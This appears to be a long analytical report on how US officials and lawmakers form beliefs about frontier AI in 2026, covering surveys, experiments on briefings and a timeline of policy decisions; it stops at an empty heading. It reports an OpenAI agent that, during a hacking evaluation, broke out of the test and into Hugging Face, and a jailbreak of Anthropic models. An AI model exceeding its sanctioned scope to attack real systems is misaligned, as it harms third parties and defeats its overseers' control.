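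Eleanor Hawkins (2026) also reports in Axios that 69% of Republican policymakers use AI daily, compared with 57% of Democrats. At work, 13% of Democrats avoid it entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans. But only 30% of Republicans and 23% of Democrats find it helpful in shaping their perspectives. In both parties, then, most daily users either don't form opinions with AI or don't like to admit it. If admitting it has become less embarrassing since 2025, that could explain some of the rise.

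The survey asked about AI as a source of views on any topic, so a staff member who asks a chatbot to explain farm subsidies could count among the 27% without having any opinion about AGI. Daily use teaches officials something about released products, but it can mislead them if they use an old or free version or ask only for simple things.

ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments were using it effectively. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey. It covers adoption and attitudes, but not what officials think the most advanced models can do.

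### What members of Congress say in public

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, tried to cover every member of Congress. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's public statements about AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about human extinction, and how much competition with China drove their views.

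GPT-4o assigned a probability to each possible score, and the author recorded the weighted average. If it gave equal probability to 90 and 30, for example, the member got 60. A member whose statements were consistently lukewarm would also get about 60, so a middling score could mean either mild interest or statements that were hard to interpret.

The post names 21 members of Congress, about 4% of the total, as taking AGI seriously. They are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. The post includes them because their recorded statements treated very powerful AI as a real prospect, but they worried about different things. Representative Ted Lieu had said that AI could "destroy the world, literally". Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, were mainly or only concerned about losing a race with China. The evidence was also uneven, and the post includes Representative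 Jill Tokuda based on what its author calls very limited public statements.

Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from another 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Some may have had no view. Others may have kept their opinions private, or spoken on local radio or in a committee recording that a web search doesn't reach. The method is especially bad at detecting what members learned in classified briefings, because they aren't supposed to repeat it.

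The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, and judged a sample of the scores to be reasonable but noisy. A better check would have several people score the same statements without seeing the model's scores and measure how often they agree. The exercise cost about $300, so a researcher could easily repeat it every few months. The January list is already out of date. It leaves out Senators John Kennedy and Elizabeth Warren, who both spoke about losing control of AI after Geoffrey Hinton's briefing in September. They may have changed their minds or just started to say what they already thought.

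What members of Congress say can be hard to classify, as a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 shows. AP reported that Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the executives and academics there whether anyone believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put guardrails in place. Representative Dave Min, also a Democrat, feared a "revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on ordinary people.

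Crane was asking a question, so the record doesn't show his own answer. A model scoring his words might well rate him as very worried about extinction. The rating might be right, but he could also have wanted the experts to reassure him. One of them, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said he didn't think AI would kill us.

Representative Eric Burlison is on the January list because of his concern about China. At the roundtable, though, he sounded enthusiastic about AI. He called one company's automated factories the "closest thing to Star Trek" he had seen, and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. He may be both concerned and enthusiastic, since a person who thinks AI is powerful enough to decide a contest with China has good reason to want the factories in his district.

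Other members worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, about sexual deepfakes and about AI's energy use. Representative John McGuire feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal action. Many also brought up Mythos. The roundtable came before Anthropic's demonstration to the House Homeland Security Committee in May, so these members were probably reacting to the company's announcement and the press coverage. If members were already alarmed by an announcement, their alarm after a demonstration shouldn't count as evidence that it changed their minds.

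### Belief, speech and knowledge

| Study | Whose views | How it chose them | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security practitioners | Professional networks and referrals | Confidential forecasts and opinions |
| Hatz and colleagues | 1,028 local elected officials | Random samples in two years | Expectations, policy preferences and how informed officials feel |
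| Penta survey, in Axios | 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff | From Congress, the administration and agencies | Use of AI and its influence on opinions |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | All members of Congress | Everyone in office | Public statements, as scored by a model |
| Roundtable, in AP | Members of one House subcommittee | Those who attended and spoke | What they chose to say in front of reporters |

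These findings don't show that officials privately expect AGI by 2032 but are afraid to say so. The 2032 forecast comes from people who mostly work on AI policy, very few of whom had been in Congress, while those staying silent are members of Congress, many of whom have never specialised in AI. To find out, a researcher would have to survey members in confidence and compare each one's answers with their public statements.

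A member's speeches could differ from their survey answers without the member being dishonest, since members have limited time and tend to talk about what their voters or committees care about. One commenter on the January post warned that members may also say they are worried and then vote against every bill on the subject. Voting records and drafted bills are better evidence than speeches or surveys of what a member will do.

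None of these studies tests whether officials know what AI can do. Officials can feel informed, or use a chatbot every day, without knowing this. Campaigners report that many lawmakers know very little, but their reports are also based on impressions.

The IST survey comes closest. In an optional section, 42 respondents, most of them cybersecurity experts, said which hacking tasks they thought AI agents could already do. Of these, 92% thought agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% thought they could match human experts on specific tasks. The researchers didn't mark these answers right or wrong. The answer about vulnerabilities fits what Mozilla and Cloudflare found when they used Mythos on their own products. The answer about matching experts is too vague to mark because it depends on which tasks each respondent had in mind.

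Some of the survey's questions have no agreed answer yet, so responses to them can't fairly be marked wrong. Of the 25 people who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, a third said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon. The laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues was too small to settle whether it does, even for the models of mid-2025.

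Hacking is a better subject for a test of knowledge, because the UK AI Security Institute publishes results on defined tasks. An examiner could describe ten of these tasks and ask officials to estimate how often a named model succeeds at each. The size and direction of their errors would show how much they know and whether they overestimate or underestimate AI. A committee could give its members these questions before and after a demonstration, and give them twice to colleagues who didn't attend.

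## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Officials who are worried about AI after a demonstration may have attended because they were already worried. Random assignment removes this problem because the groups differ beforehand only by chance. Researchers have run randomized experiments on legislators, mayors and development officials, mostly with emails, briefings and research results.

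### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the study closest to AI policy, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got a story about AI, some got expert information, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they emphasised technological competition or ethics.

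Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emphasizing ethics drew about as much engagement as emphasizing competition.

These percentages are relative to the control group. If, for example, 5% of control offices engaged, the figures would be 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories, and more than 93% of offices in each group would have ignored the email. The increase would still be useful to a think tank that can send thousands of emails almost for free.

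Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe the stories as just as "persuasive" as expert information, but the experiment measured attention. A legislator may have clicked on the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, without changing their opinion of the technology. A click also doesn't show whether the legislator or an aide was reading.

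*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story can attract attention and still lose support, so the number of members who talk about a demonstration afterwards may be a misleading measure of its success.

Schiff and Schiff ran their experiment in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. Party politics has changed too. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking in the United States as seemingly bipartisan and studies how that changed. If Republicans and Democrats now respond differently to messages about ethics and competition, the two messages could still do equally well on average while appealing to different people.

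### Briefings in person

In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment that more closely resembled the private briefings that AI companies and campaigners give. He worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator.

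This design provides a lot of data from a small legislature. With 75 legislators and 16 bills, there are 1,200 legislator-bill pairs, and Zelizer gave briefings for about 300 of them. He could compare a legislator's support for the four bills he had explained to her with her support for the other 12, so it didn't matter if some legislators supported almost everything. A researcher could do the same with AI by briefing one member on hacking and another on biology, then asking both about both subjects.

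The evidence on whether such briefings work is mixed. The Niskanen Center presents Zelizer's experiment as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But in *Limits of Lobbying* (2022), Zelizer notes that neither of two other studies found that policy expertise alone reliably changes what legislators do. In one, Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a legislator's staff could change the legislator's position, but only if the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol.

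That finding lends some support to critics who thought the intimate setting of Sam Altman's 2023 dinner for House members helped him. It also makes reactions to such events harder to interpret, because the meal and the company may have partly caused the reactions that attendees attribute to the technology.

### How officials weigh research results

To find out whether officials draw the right conclusions from evidence, researchers need to know what the officials believed beforehand. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

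Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects on school enrolment of a programme such as cash payments to families. The researchers then showed them hypothetical study results, including one two percentage points better or worse than the person's own estimate. The researchers randomly varied whether the results came with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none. Participants then gave their probabilities again.

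Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person moved towards the new results, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means adopting them fully. People who got good news moved 0.17 further. The difference fell to 0.08, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers left out people who moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Only 55% of the answers fell between 0 and 1, so many people were either reasoning in some other way or struggling with the task.

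People also paid too little attention to the margin of error. In a simulation with six new studies, the typical respondent would end up expecting an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while someone who started with the same beliefs and followed Bayes' rule would expect 4.1. The respondent would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than under Bayes' rule.

The bias towards good news is hard to apply to AI. A model that is excellent at hacking is good news for an agency that wants to use it for defence and bad news for one that has to protect hospitals from it. The finding about margins of error applies more easily, and Vivalt and Coville found a partial remedy. People took better account of precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent margin of error. An official may therefore learn more from "3 of 10 attempts" than from "between 7% and 65%".

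Uncertainty did affect how people chose to spend real money. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided funds between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. Those who saw wider margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments and 5.7 points more to research. If officials treat AI tests the same way, being frank about a test's limits could help win funding for a better one.

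In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied how 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, responded to research on programmes for young children. The officials received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could trade some for a study's findings. On average, they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they shifted their own estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. The researchers found no sign that good news influenced officials more than bad news, so officials in general may not share the bias that Vivalt and Coville found.

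Both experiments found that officials underreact to the amount of evidence. The Brazilian experiment included one study of 1,420 people in Colombia and another of 130 in Jamaica. Under some simplifying assumptions, the Colombian study should have had about 11 times as much influence relative to the officials' earlier beliefs, but it had only 1.8 times as much. The officials may have given the large study too little weight, the small one too much, or both. If officials reason about AI in the same way, one live run could influence them almost as much as a record of 100 attempts.

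The source of the evidence also matters. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers gave a local expert's recommendation as much weight as an extra 5.4 percentage points of school enrolment, which is more than most programmes achieve. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in the United States preferred large studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Officials with those preferences might not notice that a demonstration of a chatbot's advice on weapons lacks a comparison with a search engine.

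### Mayors who changed a policy

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether evidence changes what officials do. At a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter explained what the letters say and how much they had increased tax payments elsewhere, took questions and handed out a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls to ask whether they were sending reminders.

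Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the others, rather than only those who attended, because keen mayors may be more likely both to attend and to send reminders. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. The study attributed the whole difference between the groups to them by dividing it by the attendance rate. It estimated that attending made a municipality 10.3 percentage points more likely to send reminders, compared with 31.7% of the control group that sent them. Averaged over all the invited mayors, the effect was about four points.

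The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Mayors and their finance staff, interviewed separately, gave similar answers, which is encouraging. The finance staff of mayors who attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information seems to have spread beyond the attendees.

The experiment can't show that the research findings persuaded the mayors. Some may just have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation with no evidence might have worked equally well. Supporters of AI demonstrations face the same problem. If an agency patches its software after watching Claude Mythos Preview find a flaw, a phone call telling it to patch might have had the same effect.

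Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. A Brazilian mayor can also introduce them without persuading a legislature, whereas a member of Congress who wants to license frontier models needs the agreement of hundreds of colleagues, despite opposition from people with a lot of money at stake. The result is therefore a better guide to whether a briefing would persuade the head of a water utility to adopt an inexpensive defence against hacking than to whether it would lead to an AI law.

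### Readings for AI experts

An experiment on beliefs about AI itself found that a short reading had no clear effect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. They rated nine statements from 1 to 5 before and after the reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

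Field's survey randomly assigned each person one of four texts to read. One was by the eminent computer scientist Stuart Russell, on the difficulty of making AI do what people want. Another was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future, and a third was Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies. The control was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which didn't mention extinction. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the increase could have been due to chance.

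Field suggests that experts hold robust worldviews that resist such material, which may be true, but the survey was too small to show it. Only 87 people reached the final part after the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading would detect smaller changes, but could still easily miss a modest one.

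Experts also had less room to change their views than most legislators would. Before reading anything, 77% of them already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, people who knew more about a programme typically changed their estimates less. A legislator who has only used a chatbot to edit a speech has much more to learn from one session.

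The texts were mostly arguments about the future, and a sceptical expert can reject an argument by disputing one of its assumptions. An official who has just watched a model break into a network would find that harder to dispute, and can also ask the presenter to try something else. These are reasons to expect a live demonstration to change beliefs more than a text does, but not necessarily to make them more accurate. The model may have failed many times before the attempt shown, and an expert would be more likely than a legislator to ask about that.

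### Acting out a crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a crisis as if it were happening. The organisers write a scenario and may assign roles, such as the health secretary or the head of an intelligence agency. A facilitator describes the opening events, and the participants discuss what they would do. The facilitator then adds new developments, some of which may depend on the participants' decisions. Afterwards everyone discusses what went wrong. The war game that House members played in July 2026, in which an AI agent simulated Chinese cyberattacks, was a more elaborate exercise of this kind.

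In January 2026, RAND and the organisation Helena brought 22 experts to Washington for two days to work through three biological threats involving AI: a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, an attack on agriculture with an engineered fungus, and an attack on infrastructure with bacteria. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter drafted with help from an AI model, reports that the group proposed a central system called "BioTrust" to verify the identity of people who buy biological materials.

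An exercise like this can reveal how people reason. If participants spend an hour arguing about who has the authority to shut down a laboratory, the organisers have found a gap in the law, or at least in what the participants know about it. A survey would probably miss this gap, because few people would think to raise the question until they needed the answer.

Without a comparison group, there is no way to show that the exercise caused anyone's views. According to the newsletter, checking buyers' identities had been gaining support in biosecurity for several years, so the experts may have already favoured it when they arrived. They also talked to each other for two days. If one persuasive virologist won over the other 21, a count of 22 supporters would greatly overstate the evidence.

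Such an exercise, like the House war game, doesn't measure what AI can do, but participants who plan for an AI-designed virus may well leave feeling that one is more likely.

Organisers could turn a tabletop exercise into an experiment by running it with many groups and randomly choosing which groups get a version with one detail changed. For example, half the groups might hear that an AI model helped the attackers, while the other half hear that a trained scientist did. If the groups that heard about AI were much more likely to restrict AI models but no more likely to restrict sales of DNA, the mention of AI would have changed their policy. Each group would count as one observation, so 200 people in groups of five would provide only 40 observations.

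### An experiment on live demonstrations

None of these experiments randomly assigned officials to watch a live AI system. A researcher could randomly assign officials to either a demonstration or a written test report and compare their responses.

She would first recruit 200 legislative offices that agree to a 45-minute session on AI and hacking, without telling them which kind. Assigning them at random after they agree avoids the problem of the Brazilian mayors who never turned up. In 100 offices, a presenter would run a named model once, live, on a simulated network. In the other 100, the same presenter would go through a written report on the same model and task, including how many attempts the model made, how many succeeded and whether the safeguards were on. A third group could have its session after the final survey, to show whether either kind is better than no session.

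The same person in each office would take the test suggested earlier for committee members before the session, after it, and again six months later. Each time, they would estimate the model's success rate on each of ten hacking tasks. The researcher would score accuracy as the average distance between these estimates and the measured rates. To measure those rates, the testers should run each task at least 100 times instead of ten. The researcher would measure alarm separately by asking how worried the official is about AI hacking.

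A demonstration can easily make an official more alarmed but less accurate. Suppose the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time and an official guesses 10%. If she sees it succeed once and raises her guess to 90%, she has correctly learned that the model is more dangerous than she thought, but her error has grown from 20 points to 60. A colleague who reads the report and guesses 35% is less alarmed and off by only 5 points. Some of the ten tasks should be ones the model nearly always fails, to test whether officials who see one success overestimate the model on those tasks too.

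With 100 offices in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. This is 2.8 × √(2/100), where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the standard deviation of officials' errors is 25 points, the detectable difference is 10 points. The table shows how this difference changes with the design.

| Comparison | Offices in each group | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
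|---|---|---|
| Demonstration against report | 100 | 0.40 |
| The same, adjusting for answers before the session (correlation 0.7) | 100 | 0.28 |
| The same without adjustment, but with ten offices sharing each session (correlation 0.1 within a session) | 100 | 0.55 |
| Saw the model succeed against saw it fail | 50 | 0.56 |

Separate sessions are worth the trouble, because offices that share a session see the same run and hear each other's reactions.

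The last row assumes that the presenter demonstrates a task the model completes half the time. By chance, about 50 offices would see a success and 50 a failure. Comparing the two groups would show how much a single run affects officials' estimates of the model's success rate. For a stricter test, the presenter could first tell officials that the model had succeeded in 50 of 100 earlier attempts. One more attempt should then barely change their estimates. If officials who saw a success still gave much higher estimates than those who saw a failure, officials would be giving the run far too much weight.

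The presenter shouldn't work for the developer, and nobody should be able to rehearse until a run goes well and then show a recording of it. Using a model already on sale would make both conditions easier to meet, although the results might not apply to an unreleased model that attracts more publicity.

Detecting an effect on policy would take many more offices. To detect an increase as large as the one among the mayors who attended, from about 32% to 42%, the researcher would need about 340 offices in each group, and Congress doesn't have enough offices to fill both groups. The state legislatures do, and she could check which legislators later sponsored bills on AI security without surveying them again.

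## From briefings to policy in 2026

Nobody can rerun the spring of 2026 without the briefings on Claude Mythos Preview to see whether President Trump would still have signed an AI order that June. For one-off events like this, historians and political scientists use process tracing. They take a claim that one thing caused another, work out what evidence they should find if the claim is true, and look for it in the timing of events, the reasons people gave, and drafts and memos. Then they check whether they would expect the same evidence under a rival explanation.

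A briefing can only have caused a decision that came after it. But that order is weak evidence of a cause, because in a year with dozens of briefings almost any decision will follow one. A memo in which officials wrote that they acted because of a briefing would nearly settle the matter, but officials seldom write such memos, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the briefing had no effect.

Suppose a historian thinks there is a 40% chance that a briefing influenced an order. The timing might be 90% likely to fit if the briefing had an influence and 60% likely to fit if it didn't, so a fit raises her estimate only to 50%. A memo naming the briefing might be 20% likely to exist and be found if the briefing had an influence, and 1% likely if it didn't. Finding the memo would raise her estimate from 40% to 93%, while searching and not finding it would lower her estimate only to 35%.

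The table grades how strong the case is that a briefing influenced each of the main American decisions of 2026. A phone call counts as a briefing if the caller used it to tell officials what a model could do. In a strong case, the timing fits, people involved name the briefing as the trigger, and no other explanation fits as well. In a partial case, what officials had heard about a model probably mattered, but they could have learned it from public sources, or something else also influenced the decision. In a weak case, there is little evidence beyond the timing, or another explanation fits better.

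| Date in 2026 | Decision | Case for a briefing's influence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Treasury and Federal Reserve chiefs meet bank leaders | Partial |
| 17 April | White House discusses working with Anthropic again | Partial |
| Spring | Officials resist wider corporate access to Mythos | Weak |
| May | White House drops an AI order | Weak |
| 2 June | Trump signs an AI order | Partial |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's newest models | Strong |
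| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the restrictions | Partial |
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Partial |
| 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Weak |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Weak |
| 2–3 December | Members of Congress release the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | Weak |

### Mythos reaches the Treasury and the White House

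Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank leaders the same week Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Curi reported that one worry at the time was that hackers could use such a model to break into the financial system. The officials evidently thought Anthropic's claims were too serious to ignore, since neither competition with China nor public opinion can explain the timing of the meeting.

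It's harder to establish where they got those claims, because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement and then told the public much the same thing. Bessent and Powell could have been reacting to the news, unless they arranged the meeting before the announcement, in which case private information must have prompted it.

On 17 April Bessent joined a meeting between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A court had blocked Trump's ban on government use of the company's products the month before. A Trump adviser told Curi that people were complaining and that Wiles would hear Amodei out, decide which parts were nonsense and plan what to do next. The adviser's account suggests that officials planned the meeting as a briefing.

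However, the Treasury and other agencies had asked for access to Mythos before Amodei arrived, so the meeting can't have created their interest. One official who disliked Anthropic's tactics conceded that the company was using the model to win friends in government. The remark carries some weight because the official had no wish to flatter the company. But an agency with a network to protect had good reason to want a tool that finds flaws, whether it heard about it from Amodei or a newspaper.

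Officials were less keen for Anthropic to give Mythos to more companies. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, around the start of June the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls, which limit who outside the country may use a technology. The White House said it had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to an entity abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had worked closely with the government on expanding access. The source also said Anthropic had withdrawn access in this case and hadn't needed the threat to do so.

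Competition with China explains this resistance better than any briefing does. Officials had to believe that Mythos was worth keeping from China, and a briefing may have convinced them, but news about who had the model triggered their resistance.

### The order of 2 June

Until the spring, the administration had mostly tried to reduce regulation of the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this approach through an action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December and a set of recommendations to Congress in March 2026. As AP summarises them, the March recommendations asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. That list didn't include testing models for hacking ability, but less than three months later Trump signed an order setting up a classified test of it.

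The order's date and content suggest that what changed in between was the arrival of models that were very good at hacking, most prominently Mythos. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) describes the order as directing agencies to counter cybersecurity threats from AI. Other explanations fit less well. If public unease had been the main cause, officials would more likely have started with children, jobs or electricity bills. Competition with China had been constant for years and had mostly pushed the administration towards fewer rules. OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July.

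So there is a strong case that Mythos led to the order, but only a partial one that private briefings did. By June, anyone could read Anthropic's announcement and the British government's test results, and nothing in the published order seems to depend on a fact that officials could have learned only in private. The House members who watched Mythos on 13 May are especially unlikely to have influenced the order, because they don't write executive orders and there is no sign that any of them told Trump what they had seen.

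Anthropic's and OpenAI's briefings in April came before both the AI order that the White House dropped in May and the order that Trump signed, so they can't explain why only one was signed. Other considerations must have decided what the administration would accept.

One clue is that the maximum review period for a new model was cut from 90 days to 30, according to R&D World. Industry lobbying and competition with China could explain the change about equally well, since a shorter review suits both the companies and officials who fear losing ground to China. A historian could learn much more by comparing the May and June drafts line by line and finding out who asked for each change.

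### How Anthropic's models went offline

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. Jassy was concerned that people could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, Axios reported. On Friday night, the government imposed export controls on both models.

The Commerce Department barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to comply. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says that Washington forced the suspension, which fairly describes the effect, though the company chose how to comply.

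The known accounts don't show that officials had much evidence. Amazon had reported that a jailbreak was possible. Nobody has made public how many attempts it took, what the jailbroken model then did, or whether a government scientist repeated the result before Friday night. One day would have been very little time to repeat it. Officials later described the finding as narrow, according to the five senators who wrote to the administration in August.

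The fact that someone can jailbreak a model is also a weak reason to single it out. Researchers have bypassed the safeguards of many models, and Axios notes that perfect resistance may be impossible. To justify restricting Mythos and Fable but not their rivals, officials would have needed to know that these two were easier to jailbreak or more harmful once jailbroken, and an outside expert could have tested either claim.

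The two sides gave Axios very different accounts, mostly anonymously. An administration official said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the company first responded to Amazon's report by denying that there was a real issue. Anthropic says that the government explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the problem. All of this could be true if officials approved the release, then heard from Jassy and changed their minds. A written approval, if there was one, would show what they had agreed to and when.

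Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. The charge is odd, because early access under the order was voluntary and agencies were only ten days into the 60 they had to set it up. Anthropic may have ignored the spirit of the order, but there was no finished procedure to break.

Axios blames the outcome largely on personalities. One source said that Anthropic and the administration "just speak in different languages". After the models went offline, the company published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report and brought in a cybersecurity expert whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat". This bad feeling helps explain why officials imposed export controls when a few phone calls might have been enough. But relations had been poor for months, and officials had threatened controls before without imposing them, so Jassy's call best explains why they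 acted that Friday.

Jassy had a financial reason to keep quiet, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Officials could reasonably take a warning from him more seriously than one from a rival, but they still needed someone to check what he told them.

This is the strongest case from 2026 of a private communication changing policy. The events took about a day, the administration's own account starts with the call, and Anthropic's response confirms that Amazon made a report. Officials also seem to have acted on a claim, without a demonstration or a test of their own.

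Anthropic got its models back after talks. Officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of the company's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday 15 June. Anthropic also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to work out how it should follow the June order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

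The technical staff may have convinced officials that the jailbreak was minor, or shown them that the company had fixed it. Officials may also have wanted a way out of a restriction that had cut off American customers along with foreign ones. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might be enough. Someone could have told these explanations apart by trying Amazon's jailbreak again on the restored models, because if it still worked, the controls had done little for security.

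### Congress before and after Hugging Face

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes the timing, but the order can't have caused the draft, because Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months.

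According to LawAI, a legal think tank, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability motivated her to support the bill. That is as clear a statement of cause as any legislator made in 2026, but she credited a public announcement. It also explains only her own support. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, and he started before Trahan was persuaded, so Mythos seems to have brought him a partner for a project he already had.

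On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. House members introduced two AI bills on 23 July, but the timing alone does not show that the attack prompted both.

The first was the FRONTIER Act, a shorter version of the June draft. The bill's history shows that the attack had little to do with it. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to the bill, has 21 July in its file name, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July. A bill like that takes more than a night to draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, treats seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters said that the sponsors had used the time to improve the draft with outside advice, and that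 he wanted uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state laws.

The second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. The press linked the bill to the attack, as in the headline *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

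But the bill doesn't fit the attack very well. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agent used an unreleased model and began during a test. If Lieu and Moran had written the bill in response to the attack, they would surely have covered incidents like it. They more likely had most of the text ready and used the news to launch it.

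Lieu, too, was alarmed about AI before the attack. He had said before 2026 that it could destroy the world, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "catastrophic harm". The attack probably influenced when he acted much more than what he proposed. He also hosted Sam Altman's dinner for House members in 2023, but a dinner three years earlier does little to explain a bill in July 2026.

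By September the attack and similar incidents were among the main reasons people gave for wanting a law. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. They also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. These groups therefore didn't think any private briefings lawmakers had received by then were enough.

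An attack is in some ways better evidence than a demonstration. No presenter chose Hugging Face as an easy target, and OpenAI had good reason to wish its agent had failed. The attack shows that a model told to hack within a test may go outside it. The UK AI Security Institute's results on Mythos couldn't show this, because the institute's testers had directed the model to its target. The attack doesn't show that a model would start hacking during ordinary work, since OpenAI said that the evaluation prompted models to pursue advanced hacking.

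Another cause of legislation other than briefings was a public statement by people in the industry. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, which over 1,300 people working at the top AI companies signed in July. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The signatories know things about unreleased models that legislators don't, but they made their case publicly, so no private briefing was necessary.

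### The September accord

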